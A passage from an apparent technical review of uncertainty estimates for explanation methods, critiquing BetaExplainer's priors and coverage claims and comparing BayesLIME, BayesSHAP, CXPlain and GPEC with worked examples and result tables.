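The printed algorithm uses the same symbol for the returned weights and the random draws, and does not specify whether the user receives one draw per edge or an average over many. This choice can change which edge ranks higher. If Ana's edge had the distribution Beta(7,3) and Ben's had Beta(6,4), Ben's edge would rank higher in about three runs out of ten with single draws, but Ana's would always rank higher with averages.

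Either way, the output is one number per edge. The program could also print each edge's standard deviation with almost no extra work, since the fitted α and β determine it, but Sloneker and colleagues do not report it for any edge.

### How wide should the distribution be?

Suppose someone did print the standard deviations. To see what they would depend on, take a single edge and a made-up loss that is lowest when its weight is 0.7:

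*L*(*M*) = −[0.7 log *M* + 0.3 log(1 − *M*)].

We have to choose a multiplier λ to turn a loss *L* into a likelihood, exp(−λ*L*). With the prior Beta(0.8, 0.6), the posterior is Beta(0.8 + 0.7λ, 0.6 + 0.3λ). At λ = 10 this is the Beta(7.8, 3.6) from the coin-flip example, with standard deviation 0.13. At λ = 100 it is Beta(70.8, 30.6), with standard deviation 0.045.

The two differ only in the weight we gave the loss; the network and the graph are the same. The number of trials would determine λ for real coin flips, but λ has no natural value for a fixed network. Anyone who wants to interpret the width as uncertainty therefore has to justify the choice of λ or check the resulting intervals against something known.

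The independence assumption causes a different error. If Ana's and Ben's edges are redundant, their weights are negatively correlated in the true posterior. Variational inference with independent distributions can't represent this correlation and makes each distribution too narrow. For two normally distributed weights with a correlation of −0.8, the fitted standard deviation is 60% of the correct one, so an interval labeled 95% would contain the weight only 76% of the time. Beta distributions won't follow these figures exactly, but redundant edges are common enough in real graphs that the problem is worth testing for.

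### The starting distributions

Sloneker and colleagues used six different priors for their seven datasets. Five of the datasets come from ShapeGGen, a generator of artificial graphs, and their names begin with SG. The other two come from SERGIO, a simulator of gene activity, with 25% or 50% of the measurements set to zero. The last three columns follow from the Beta formulas.

| Dataset | Prior | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that a weight exceeds 0.5 |
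|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG-BASE, SG-UNFAIR | Beta(0.8, 0.6) | 0.57 | 0.32 | 59% |
| SG-HETEROPHILIC | Beta(0.7, 0.6) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 55% |
| SG-LESSINFORM | Beta(0.6, 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 50% |
| SG-MOREINFORM | Beta(0.8, 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 50% |
| SERGIO, 25% zeros | Beta(0.55, 0.65) | 0.46 | 0.34 | 45% |
| SERGIO, 50% zeros | Beta(0.5, 0.95) | 0.34 | 0.30 | 31% |

All of these distributions are U-shaped because both parameters are below 1. Under Beta(0.8, 0.6), 32% of the weights fall within 0.1 of either end, compared with 20% if all weights were equally likely. The central 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.997. An edge with this distribution is probably close to fully in or fully out, with slightly better odds of being in, so the mean of 0.57 isn't a typical weight.

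The abstract of *BetaExplainer* calls the prior "sparsity-inducing", meaning that it favours dropping edges. That description fits the two gene datasets. For the other five, the prior has a mean of at least 0.5, so it pushes weights towards 0 or 1 without favouring removal.

If an edge has no effect on the network's output, comparing outputs provides no signal for changing that edge's distribution, so it should stay roughly where it started. If we count edges with a mean weight of at least 0.5 as important, this edge counts as important when its distribution starts at Beta(0.8, 0.6) but not when it starts at Beta(0.5, 0.95). GSAT's preset rate has the same effect on edges that carry no information. Short training adds to the problem because it can leave even a relevant edge near its starting point, and Sloneker and colleagues ran BetaExplainer for only 25 epochs on every dataset.

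The BetaExplainer researchers chose the prior's α and β, the learning rate and the number of epochs by looking for the most balanced results across their evaluation metrics, two of which compare the explanation with the known answer. The baselines' settings were also chosen for performance, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair. But a prior chosen this way isn't prior knowledge in the usual sense, and a biologist with a new dataset couldn't repeat the procedure, because the true interactions are what the biologist is trying to find.

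### Tests on artificial graphs and simulated genes

ShapeGGen comes from Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. The version used here joins 1,200 small subgraphs into a graph of about 13,000 nodes, such that each node has one or two house-shaped motifs in its immediate neighbourhood. The number of houses determines the node's class, so the edges of the houses are the ground-truth explanation. In SG-BASE, neighbouring nodes tend to share a class and 4 of 11 node features are informative. Each of the other graphs alters one property:

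- SG-HETEROPHILIC tends to connect nodes of different classes.
- SG-UNFAIR has a protected feature that is negatively correlated with the class.
- SG-MOREINFORM raises the share of informative features to 8 in 11.
- SG-LESSINFORM lowers it to 4 in 21.

Sloneker and colleagues scored the explanations in three ways. The Jaccard index divides the number of correctly chosen edges by the number of edges that are in the explanation, the ground truth or both. If an explanation contains six edges, four of them correct, and misses four other correct edges, its Jaccard index is 4/10. The F1 score combines precision, the share of chosen edges that are correct, with recall, the share of correct edges that the explainer chose. Here it is 0.57. For any single explanation, F1 equals 2*J*/(1 + *J*), where *J* is the Jaccard index, so a method that scores higher on one will also score higher on the other,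 and the two results amount to one piece of evidence.

The third metric, unfaithfulness, is 1 − exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence between the network's output on the full graph and its output on the explanation alone. Lower is better. If the network gives a class 90% on the full graph and 80% on the explanation, unfaithfulness is 0.04. If it gives the class only 40% on the explanation, unfaithfulness is 0.42.

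BetaExplainer had better average scores than GNNExplainer on every metric for all five ShapeGGen graphs. The difference in unfaithfulness was statistically significant on all five, but the differences in Jaccard and F1 were significant only on SG-BASE and SG-MOREINFORM. BetaExplainer also had lower unfaithfulness than SubgraphX on four graphs, significantly so on three, but higher unfaithfulness on SG-MOREINFORM. Sloneker and colleagues point out that BetaExplainer minimises nearly the same quantity that unfaithfulness measures, which probably explains much of its advantage on that metric.

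These averages cover ten seeds. Each dataset had one trained network with one listed training seed, so the ten seeds seem to have varied only the explainer. If so, the error bars leave out model uncertainty. The ShapeGGen scores also come from the best-performing subgraph, following the benchmark's practice, but a user who needs an explanation for a particular node can't choose the one on which the explainer does best.

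The gene experiments are closer to the intended use. SERGIO simulated 100 genes in 1,000 cells of each of two types, following a known regulatory network, and the graph neural network had to predict the cell type. Sloneker and colleagues built its input graph by connecting genes whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.35, rather than using the true regulatory network, because a real laboratory would have to build its graph in a similar way. The resulting graph contains false edges and lacks some true ones, and no explainer can recover the missing edges.

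BetaExplainer achieved a significantly higher F1 score than both baselines on both gene datasets. Its accuracy was about the same as theirs, but accuracy is a poor measure when most edges are unimportant. For example, if 10 of 200 edges matter, an explainer that selects nothing is 95% accurate. In the best explanations the paper shows, GNNExplainer returned only two edges and SubgraphX returned none. When Sloneker and colleagues stopped counting the missing true edges as errors, scores rose sharply and BetaExplainer kept its lead in F1.

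Sloneker and colleagues acknowledge that GNNExplainer may have had higher precision, and that BetaExplainer's advantage came from recall. That advantage doesn't fit the original motive well, because a laboratory that can afford to test 20 interactions cares mainly about how many of those 20 are real, and may not mind missing others. They reply that very few of the highest-weighted edges were false, so users could test only those. However, they don't compare the two methods' precision among the top 10 or 20 edges, which would be the relevant comparison.

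BetaExplainer was also slower in most cases. Over 50 epochs, it took 11 to 22 seconds on the ShapeGGen graphs, while GNNExplainer took 2 to 3.4. SubgraphX was faster than BetaExplainer on four of the five graphs, but on SG-BASE it took 20 seconds and BetaExplainer took 11. On the gene data, BetaExplainer took 415 and 515 seconds, or 57 when it processed cells in batches, while both baselines finished in under a quarter of a second. The batched time of about a minute is short enough for a biologist who is about to spend weeks in the laboratory.

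### Discrimination is not coverage

Sloneker and colleagues support the uncertainty claim by plotting the weights of correctly and incorrectly chosen edges. Correct edges had higher weights on average. On the gene data, most correct edges had weights of at least 0.5, and nearly all the edges with the highest weights were real interactions.

This is evidence of discrimination, the ability to give true edges higher scores than false ones, which is necessary for ranking edges for laboratory tests. But the plots show how weights vary between edges, not how uncertain the weight of any one edge is.

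Coverage depends on the spread of the distributions, which none of the reported metrics measures. If we multiplied every edge's fitted α and β by ten, as in the earlier comparison of Ana's and Ben's edges, the means would stay the same, but every interval would be about a third as wide. Any explanation built from the means would keep the same Jaccard index, F1 score and unfaithfulness. At most one of the two versions can have the right coverage, and we can't tell which from these metrics.

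The experiments could also have checked whether the weights are calibrated. If a weight is the probability that an edge matters, about 80% of the edges with weights near 0.8 should belong to the ground truth. Weights can discriminate well between true and false edges without meeting this condition. For example, cubing weights of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 gives 0.34, 0.22 and 0.001, which keeps the order but changes every probability. ShapeGGen supplies the list of true edges needed for this check, so it would take only a few lines of code. Coverage is harder to test because the list has no true weights. On a small graph, one could at least compute the posterior by brute force and compare it with the fitted Beta distributions.

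The drawings of the explanations make the weights even harder to interpret. Sloneker and colleagues rescale the weights of the accepted edges in each drawing so that the lowest becomes almost 0 and the highest becomes 1. A drawing can therefore suggest a large difference between edges to which the method gives nearly equal weights, as with GSAT's rescaled probabilities.

### Could other explainers already express uncertainty?

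Sloneker and colleagues write that users can select the most probable edges with a threshold of their choice, and that this kind of uncertainty quantification "is not possible using other existing GNN interpretation methods". They name GNNExplainer and SubgraphX as examples. The claim is fair for SubgraphX, whose output is yes or no, but GNNExplainer returns a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge, and its users have always chosen a threshold. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology (2026)*, a review of explainers for drug discovery, lists the need for an arbitrary threshold as a drawback of GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer therefore already expressed uncertainty, unless doing so requires a separate spread for each edge, which BetaExplainer could provide but doesn't report.

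Seven months earlier, *Quantifying uncertainty in graph neural network explanations* (Jiang, Ling and colleagues, 2024) had introduced EU-GNN, another method that reports such a spread. It computes a saliency map many times under varying conditions and reports the variance for each node and edge. In one set of runs it adds noise to the node features and shuffles the node order. In another it changes the edges by using random walks to generate graphs similar to the original. It also varies the graph neural network itself, using an auxiliary network to turn random noise into complete sets of parameters. Each set gives a different graph neural network and a different map.

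Jiang and colleagues then split the total variance of an importance score *S* into two parts:

Var(*S*) = E[Var(*S* | Ω)] + Var(E[*S* | Ω]),

where Ω stands for the network's parameters. The first part is the average variance within a single network, and the second is the variance between networks. Say two equally plausible networks give Ana's edge the distributions Beta(70,30) and Beta(30,70). Each has a standard deviation of only 0.046. Their means are 0.7 and 0.3, so the variance between networks is 0.04, and the combined standard deviation is 0.21. BetaExplainer holds the network fixed and would report one of the two narrow distributions.

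Jiang and colleagues tested the spread on molecules from a dataset that records which compounds can enter the brain, with human annotations of the atoms and bonds that matter. They classed each atom and bond as important or not from its average score, then checked whether the variance was higher where this classification disagreed with the annotation. An AUC of 50% would mean that the variance did not help identify disagreements. EU-GNN reached 70% for atoms and 85% for bonds, slightly ahead of two other Bayesian graph networks, which had 68–69% and 80–83%.

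This is still a test of discrimination, but unlike BetaExplainer's plots, it tests the spread itself. One weakness is that the annotations record what chemists consider important, which may not be what the network relies on. EU-GNN predicted the correct class for only 66.5% of the molecules in this dataset, so it may well rely on the wrong atoms, and an accurate explanation would then count as an error.

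A stronger argument for BetaExplainer is that its Beta priors are a natural place to include biological knowledge. According to the pharmacology review, GNNExplainer doesn't account for biological plausibility and can select edges that matter statistically but make no mechanistic sense. With BetaExplainer, a biologist could start a well-documented interaction at Beta(8,2) and a doubtful one at Beta(1,4), and the fit would have to overcome those priors. Sloneker and colleagues instead gave every edge in a dataset the same prior, which can express how many edges are likely to matter but not which ones.

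### Since 2024

*BetaExplainer*, published in the *Journal of Statistical Theory and Applications* in June 2025, still claims in its abstract that existing interpretable methods can't quantify uncertainty. By then researchers were studying the reliability of graph explanations as a separate topic. *Is Your Explanation Reliable* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented ConfExplainer, which adds a module that scores how reliable an explanation is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues were mainly concerned with graphs unlike the training data, on which an explainer may fail without any outward sign. The confidence score can warn the user, but it isn't a distribution over an edge's importance.

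In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied networks that produce their own edge masks and found that copies trained with different random seeds gave inconsistent explanations. They attribute this to redundancy. When the networks are only weakly constrained to keep explanations short, the masks include edges that the prediction doesn't need, and these extra edges differ between copies. Fitting Beta distributions to a single network would miss this source of variation.

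Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, object to the kind of test that BetaExplainer relies on. They argue that an explanation should be faithful to the network, which may have learned patterns other than the planted motif. Their benchmark uses no ground truth and generated about two million explanations across ten tasks, with eight explainers that don't include BetaExplainer. One metric, stability, is 1 minus half the distance between the edge scores from two runs on the same input, with each set of scores scaled to length 1. Another, pertinence, measures how often removing edges in the explanation's order damages the prediction more than removing them in random order.

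Several widely used explainers were very stable but had poor pertinence. They gave nearly the same answer every time, and that answer was little better than chance at finding the edges the network needed. Stability can also stay high when an explanation changes in a way that matters to a user. If one run gives Mia's edges 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 and the next gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1, the top edge has changed, but stability is still 0.92.

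A distribution over edge weights also depends on whether the weights act on the graph's structure or on its messages. Di Mauro and colleagues compared two versions of GNNExplainer, one with each kind of mask. They scored both by structural deletion and by message suppression, and resampled their trained networks to get 90% bootstrap intervals for the differences. Each version clearly did better on the test that matched its own mask in only 4 of 11 combinations of dataset and network type. BetaExplainer's weights, and any intervals around them, could also depend on what the weights act on.

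Nearly two years after BetaExplainer first appeared, a review of brain-network research called for much the same thing as if it were still missing. Pakravan (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning*, covers graph neural networks that diagnose disorders from a connectome, a map of the connections between brain regions. Researchers run GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and similar tools on these networks to look for the connections that mark a disease. Pakravan warns that tiny changes in the measured connections can produce a very different explanation while the diagnosis stays the same, and asks for full posterior distributions over node and edge importance:

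*p*(*M* | *G*, *y*) = ∫ *p*(*M* | *G*, *y*, θ) *p*(θ | *D*) dθ.

Here *G* is the brain graph, *y* the diagnosis, θ the network's parameters and *D* the training data. The first factor inside the integral is the distribution of edge weights for one network, which BetaExplainer is designed to estimate. The second factor weights each possible network by how well the data support it. The integral could be roughly approximated by training several networks, fitting BetaExplainer to each and pooling the results. The review doesn't mention BetaExplainer, and Pakravan proposes the formula as future work without computing it for any graph.

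The review does include an experiment on predictions that shows how much discrimination and calibration can differ. Pakravan trained a graph attention network on brain scans from a dataset of 138 people, 74 of whom had cocaine use disorder. It classified 80% of them correctly. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy, was 12.7 percentage points. Where the network was about 95% confident, it was right 87.5% of the time, but where its confidence was near 70%, it was right more often than that. Pakravan's reported accuracies imply about 120 test predictions, and small samples tend to inflate this error, so the 12.7-point figure may be too high.

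Pakravan also estimated model uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and repeating each prediction 200 times. The spread was small for both correct and incorrect diagnoses, so doctors could not have used it to spot the errors. A distribution over edge importance could fail in the same way, with narrow intervals around the wrong connections. The consequences would be serious in the uses Pakravan has in mind, which include planning where to place electrodes for deep brain stimulation.

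## Credible intervals for feature scores: BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

The width of a BetaExplainer distribution is hard to interpret because the method has no natural count of trials. LIME and KernelSHAP have one because they run the model on altered copies of an input, and each run is a data point. We can therefore use ordinary statistics to estimate how much the scores would change with more runs. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard et al., 2020) uses this to build BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which attach a credible interval to each score.

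### Fitting a line to the model's outputs

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant an 80% chance of repaying, and we want to know how much her income, debts and savings contributed. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of her application, called perturbations. In the simplest version, each perturbation keeps some features and replaces the rest, for example with values from other applicants. We can write each perturbation as a list *z* of ones for kept features and zeros for replaced ones, so (1, 0, 1) keeps her income and savings but replaces her debts.

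LIME runs the model on every perturbation and looks for scores φ that add up to the model's outputs as closely as possible. It minimises

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − φ·*z*]²,

where *f*(*z*) is the model's output, φ·*z* is the sum of the scores of the features that *z* keeps, and π(*z*) is a weight. If income scores 0.3, keeping her income raises the fitted output by 0.3.

LIME's weights fall with distance from the original input, so the fit is closest for applications much like hers. KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, fits the same equation with weights that turn the scores into estimates of Shapley values. If a perturbation keeps *k* of *d* features, its weight is

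(*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)],

where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *d*. With four features, perturbations that keep one or three get a weight of 0.25, and those that keep two get 0.125.

### From a fit to an interval

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP turn this fit into a Bayesian regression. The likelihood is

*f*(*z*) = φ·*z* + ε, with ε normally distributed around 0 with variance σ²/π(*z*).

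The error ε is the gap between the line and the model. It isn't measurement noise, because a fixed model always gives the same output for the same perturbation. Dividing by π(*z*) encodes the assumption that gaps are small for perturbations with high weights.

The scores have a normal prior centred on zero with variance σ². This has the same effect as adding one perturbation of weight 1 for each feature, in which only that feature is present and the output is zero. The prior usually has little effect when there are hundreds of real perturbations. The prior on σ² is a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, whose two settings are a number of imaginary earlier observations and the size of their errors. Slack and colleagues set both to one millionth so that the data determine σ² almost entirely.

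Let *Z* be the table of perturbations with one per row, Π the diagonal matrix of weights, *Y* the list of outputs and *I* the identity matrix. For a given σ², the posterior distribution of the scores is normal with mean φ̂ and covariance σ²*V*, where

*V* = (*Z*ᵀΠ*Z* + *I*)⁻¹ and φ̂ = *V* *Z*ᵀΠ*Y*.

The mean φ̂ equals the score that LIME or KernelSHAP would give with the same perturbations, weights and shrinkage towards zero. The Bayesian version therefore keeps the same feature ranking and adds two quantities.

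The first is a credible interval for each score. Averaging over σ² gives a Student's t distribution, which is close to normal with this many data points, so the 95% interval is roughly φ̂ᵢ ± 1.96*s*√*V*ᵢᵢ. *s*² is the average weighted squared gap between the line and the model, plus a small term from the prior.

Slack and colleagues illustrate the intervals with a defendant from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting who will be rearrested within two years. LIME's scores with 100 perturbations contradicted its scores with 2,000. With 100, the intervals overlapped, so the most important feature was unclear. With 2,000, they were narrow enough to rank the feature "female" first. Overlap is only a rough guide to whether an order is real, so the ranking itself needs to be tested.

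The second quantity, which BayesLIME reports as *P*(ε = 0), is the height of the error term's probability density at zero. It is high when the line fits the model closely. Because it is a density rather than a probability, it can exceed 1. It is about 0.8 when the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 8 when the standard deviation is 0.05.

### How many more perturbations?

We can also run the calculation backwards and ask how many perturbations would give an interval of a chosen size. Assume that each perturbation keeps each feature with probability one half, and that the *N* perturbations have an average weight of π̄. The diagonal entries of *Z*ᵀΠ*Z* are then about π̄*N*/2, because a feature is present half the time. The other entries are about π̄*N*/4, because two features are present together a quarter of the time. Inverting this matrix gives diagonal entries of about 4/(π̄*N*)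 when there are many features, so

Var(φᵢ) ≈ 4*s*²/(π̄*N*).

If *W* is the target and *q* is the normal multiplier (1.96 for a 95% interval), we need *q* standard deviations to equal *W*. Solving for *N* and subtracting the *S* perturbations already run gives the number still to go:

*G* = 4*s*² / [π̄ × (*W*/*q*)²] − *S*.

Suppose 200 starting perturbations give a weighted error *s*² of 0.2 and an average weight of 0.5, and we want *W* = 0.1 at the 95% level. Then (0.1/1.96)² is about 0.0026, and the total number of perturbations needed is (4 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.0026), or about 615, so we need about 415 more. If the error were 0.02 instead, the total would be about 61, and the first 200 would be enough.

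Slack and colleagues describe *W* as the width of the interval, but in the formula it is half the width. The 615 perturbations therefore give an interval of ±0.1, which is 0.2 wide. To get an interval 0.1 wide, we have to enter *W* = 0.05, which quadruples the total to 2,459 and leaves 2,259 to run. The value to enter for *s*² is the average squared error, as defined above, although the theorem's text calls it a sum.

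The formula assumes that the error in the first *S* perturbations is typical of later ones. To check this, Slack and colleagues applied it to 100 MNIST images of the handwritten digit 4, starting from 200 perturbations each. The resulting intervals were close to the requested size. The estimated number of perturbations needed varied between images, from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest target and from 200 to 20,000 for stricter ones. A single default number would therefore waste time on some images and leave the scores of others imprecise.

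### The coverage results

Slack and colleagues tested the coverage of BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which is unusual for explainers. They computed 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and counted how often these contained the score from 10,000 perturbations. They explained random forests on COMPAS and German Credit (a dataset of loan applicants), a small neural network on MNIST, and VGG16 (a standard image classifier) on ImageNet photographs. For images, the features were superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels), with 20 per image.

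| Data | BayesLIME coverage (%) | BayesSHAP coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5 | 87.9 |
| German Credit | 96.9 | 89.6 |
| ImageNet, corn | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet, broccoli | 91.4 | 89.2 |
| ImageNet, French bulldog | 94.8 | 89.9 |
| ImageNet, scuba diver | 92.4 | 94.6 |
| MNIST, digit 1 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| MNIST, digit 2 | 95.8 | 97.4 |
| MNIST, digit 3 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| MNIST, digit 4 | 97.2 | 90.1 |
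| MNIST, digit 5 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| MNIST, digit 6 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| MNIST, digit 7 | 95.7 | 95.3 |

BayesLIME's coverage ranged from 91.4% to 97.2%, which is good for intervals from only 100 perturbations. BayesSHAP's ranged from 87.9% to 98.4%. On COMPAS, its intervals missed 12% of the time, more than twice the stated rate.

The difference may arise because a high weight in the regression implies a small expected error. That makes sense for LIME, because a line should fit better close to the original input. But KernelSHAP's weights come from game theory, and a perturbation with a high weight needn't lie close to the line.

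The results also depend on keeping the prior weak. In a separate test on the digit 4, Slack and colleagues increased the number of imaginary observations to 100. BayesLIME's coverage fell to 72% when those observations had almost no error. When they had large errors, coverage rose to 100%, which means the intervals were too wide.

### A narrow interval around a poor fit

The reference value in this test comes from running the same method for longer. Slack and colleagues define the true importance as the best linear fit under LIME's or KernelSHAP's weights. They prove that the uncertainty about it shrinks to zero as the number of perturbations grows, even if the model is far from linear.

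Suppose a model with two features, A and B, outputs 1 if exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. If the input we want to explain has both, removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1, so the model clearly depends on them. But the best linear fit, with equally weighted perturbations and a constant term, predicts 0.5 everywhere and gives both features a score of 0. Each score's standard deviation is 1/√*N*, so the 95% interval is about ±0.2 after 100 perturbations and ±0.02 after 10,000. These intervals could have perfect coverage in the test above, yet a reader would grow more confident that neither feature matters as they narrowed around 0.

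KernelSHAP also gives both features 0 here, which is their exact Shapley value. Adding A raises the output by 1 if A comes first and lowers it by 1 if A comes second, so the two effects cancel. The score is correct by definition, even if a reader draws the wrong conclusion from it.

BayesSHAP's interval has the opposite problem when KernelSHAP runs every possible perturbation. A model with 12 features has 4,094 perturbations that keep some features but not all. Their outputs, together with the outputs for keeping all the features and keeping none, determine the Shapley values exactly. But if the features interact, no linear model fits all the outputs, so *s*² stays above zero and the formula still produces an interval of nonzero width.

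BayesLIME addresses the first problem by also reporting the error term, ε. As perturbations accumulate, the uncertainty about the scores vanishes, but the spread of ε settles at the size of the misfit. In the example, the spread stays at 0.5 and *P*(ε = 0) stays near 0.8. A user who looks at both the score uncertainty and the error term can see that the scores are precise but the line fits poorly.

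This is a fair defence, though the error term is much harder to use than the interval. It has no obvious threshold, and it applies to the whole explanation, so it can't identify which scores are misleading. The coverage table doesn't test the error term. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail to capture a highly non-linear model.

Poor fits are common in practice. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on US census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, and explained 120 predictions with LIME. The median weighted *R*², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that LIME's linear model accounts for, was 0.545. About a fifth of the explanations had an *R*² below 0.5. Each explanation used 5,000 perturbations, enough to make a credible interval narrow even when the fit is poor. With LIME's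 default setting, which first sorts each continuous feature into bins, the median rose only to 0.623.

The choice of neighbourhood can cause similar errors. In the experiment where Zhang and colleagues had to shrink LIME's neighbourhood tenfold to find the right features, LIME by default drew perturbations with the same variance as the training data. A BayesLIME interval is calculated for a fixed neighbourhood, so at the default setting, more perturbations would have narrowed the intervals around scores for the wrong region.

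### Choosing perturbations, and the claim of greater stability

Slack and colleagues also use the posterior to choose which perturbations to run through the model. Their focused sampling generates a batch of candidates, calculates how uncertain the linear fit's prediction of the model's output is for each, and favours those with the most uncertain predictions. On photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling took 300 runs of the model to produce an explanation within a set distance of the one based on 10,000 perturbations, while random sampling took about 450.

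In the reported tests, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were on average 53% more stable than LIME and KernelSHAP, meaning that their explanations changed less when the input changed slightly. The tests used focused sampling on 40 inputs from each of four datasets, and the gains were significant in every case except BayesSHAP on German Credit. With the same perturbations, the Bayesian scores would be identical to those of the original methods, so the gain must come from the choice of perturbations and not from the intervals.

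*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* later found no such advantage on tabular data. It measured a different kind of stability, the Jaccard index between the sets of five top-ranked features from repeated runs on the same input. It also introduced EAGLE, which uses the same Bayesian regression but selects candidates by multiplying their uncertainty by their closeness to the original input. BayesLIME's focused sampling does not account for closeness, so it can use queries on distant inputs that barely affect the fit. Adult is the census dataset that Patel used, and Magic contains simulated data on high-energy gamma particles.

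| Data | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.775 |
| Adult | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.822 |
| Magic | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.785 |
| MNIST | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.825 |

An index of 0.77 would result if two-thirds of the pairs of runs differed by one feature and the rest matched. BayesLIME was about as stable as LIME on the tabular datasets and slightly more stable on images. EAGLE was more stable than both on all six datasets, and it needed 22–38% fewer queries than BayesLIME to narrow the posterior by the same amount. The mathematical guarantee behind this saving assumes that the model's outputs are linear plus noise.

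Focused sampling also takes time. With 500 queries on COMPAS, LIME took 0.11 seconds per explanation, EAGLE took 8.2 and BayesLIME took 14.6. The extra computation is worthwhile only if each run of the model is slow or expensive. Calculating the interval itself adds almost no time.

Patel measured the variation between runs by explaining the same 120 predictions several times with different random seeds. After each explanation's scores were rescaled so that their absolute values added up to 1, the age score varied 5.1 times as much between LIME runs as between KernelSHAP runs. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP. The median overlap in the top three features was 100% for both, so most of LIME's rank changes were lower down the list.

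KernelSHAP ran the model many more times than LIME, which may account for part of the gap. It tested 1,500 of the 4,094 possible combinations of features and averaged each over 40 other people's records, for 60,000 runs, while LIME used 5,000. Still, 5,000 perturbations is a generous setting for LIME, and a user who runs it once can't see the remaining variation. A BayesLIME interval is meant to estimate that variation from a single run.

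### The masking study

Slack and colleagues tested the error term in a study with 31 students and researchers who had a background in computer science. They took 15 MNIST images that the network had classified correctly and generated explanations for each, using between about 3 and 3,000 perturbations. They kept the LIME explanation with the highest fidelity, its usual measure of fit, and the BayesLIME explanation with the highest *P*(ε = 0). They then hid the most important parts of each image according to the chosen explanation and asked participants to guess the digit. Participants should make more mistakes when the hidden parts are the ones that matter.

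Participants guessed wrong 30.7% of the time for BayesLIME and 25.7% for LIME, with a one-tailed *p*-value of 0.028. This is modest evidence that the error term is better than fidelity at identifying a good explanation. The reported standard error of 0.003 for each rate is inconsistent with that *p*-value, because with errors that small, a five-point difference would give a much smaller one. The study measured which parts of a digit people need, and the network may rely on other parts. Participants never saw an interval, so the result doesn't show whether intervals help people judge an explanation.

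### Bootstrapping a trained explainer: CXPlain

A year before BayesLIME, Schwab and Karlen (2019) computed intervals for importance scores differently in *CXPlain*. They trained a second model to predict the scores, so explaining a new input takes a single pass instead of hundreds of queries.

To create the training targets, CXPlain removes one feature at a time from each training example and records how much the original model's loss rises. It then divides each rise by the sum of all the rises for that example. If the loss rises by 0.3 without income, 0.15 without debts and 0.05 without savings, the targets are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The explainer learns to predict these numbers from the input alone.

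Schwab and Karlen compute intervals by training a new explainer on each of several bootstrap samples of the training examples. They report each feature's median score, with quantiles as the ends of the interval. The width of the interval shows how much the score depends on the explainer's training examples. The original model stays fixed, as it does in BayesLIME, and the targets for every explainer are computed with the same rule for removing features. If replacing pixels with zeros gives misleading targets, all the explainers will learn them and may agree closely.

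Schwab and Karlen tested the intervals on a network that distinguishes handwritten 8s from 3s. For 100 unseen images, they ranked pixels by how much removing them changed the network's output, and compared this ranking with the explainer's. Pixels with wider 90% intervals tended to have larger ranking errors. With five explainers, interval width already correlated with ranking error significantly better than random uncertainty values did, and the correlation was stronger with 100 explainers.

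They treat a high correlation as a sign that the uncertainty is well calibrated, but the correlation measures discrimination rather than coverage, as does the test of EU-GNN's variances. It shows that the widths help to find unreliable scores, which the coverage table for BayesLIME doesn't show. A method could achieve 95% coverage overall with intervals of equal width for every feature, and those widths wouldn't help a user decide which scores to doubt.

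### GPEC and the shape of the decision boundary

Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, argue that BayesLIME, BayesSHAP and CXPlain all miss the uncertainty that comes from the shape of a classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which it switches from one class to another. If the boundary twists sharply, two patients with nearly the same cholesterol and sodium levels can get the same diagnosis but have different most important features. Each explanation may be precise, but neither reliably shows which features matter for the other patient.

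GPEC models the explainer as a function with a Gaussian process, which predicts the function's value at one input from its values at similar inputs and is less certain when few similar inputs are available. To measure how similar two inputs are, GPEC samples points on the nearby decision boundary and calculates the distances between them along the boundary. Twists in the boundary make these distances longer, which lowers the similarity and raises the uncertainty. GPEC can also add the variance that BayesSHAP or CXPlain reports for each score.

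Hill and colleagues compared the methods on a made-up two-feature problem whose boundary oscillates rapidly in the middle. GPEC's uncertainty was highest there, while BayesLIME, BayesSHAP and CXPlain gave nearly uniform uncertainty. They then trained classifiers with increasing regularisation, which penalises complexity and should make boundaries smoother. The table shows the change in average uncertainty from no regularisation to the strongest setting. The image results use a penalty on the size of the network's weights.

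| Data | GPEC | BayesSHAP | BayesLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | −26% | 0% | −2% |
| Online Shoppers | −56% | 0% | −5% |
| German Credit | −91% | −5% | −47% |
| MNIST | −67% | −68% | −70% |
| Fashion-MNIST | −83% | −77% | −74% |

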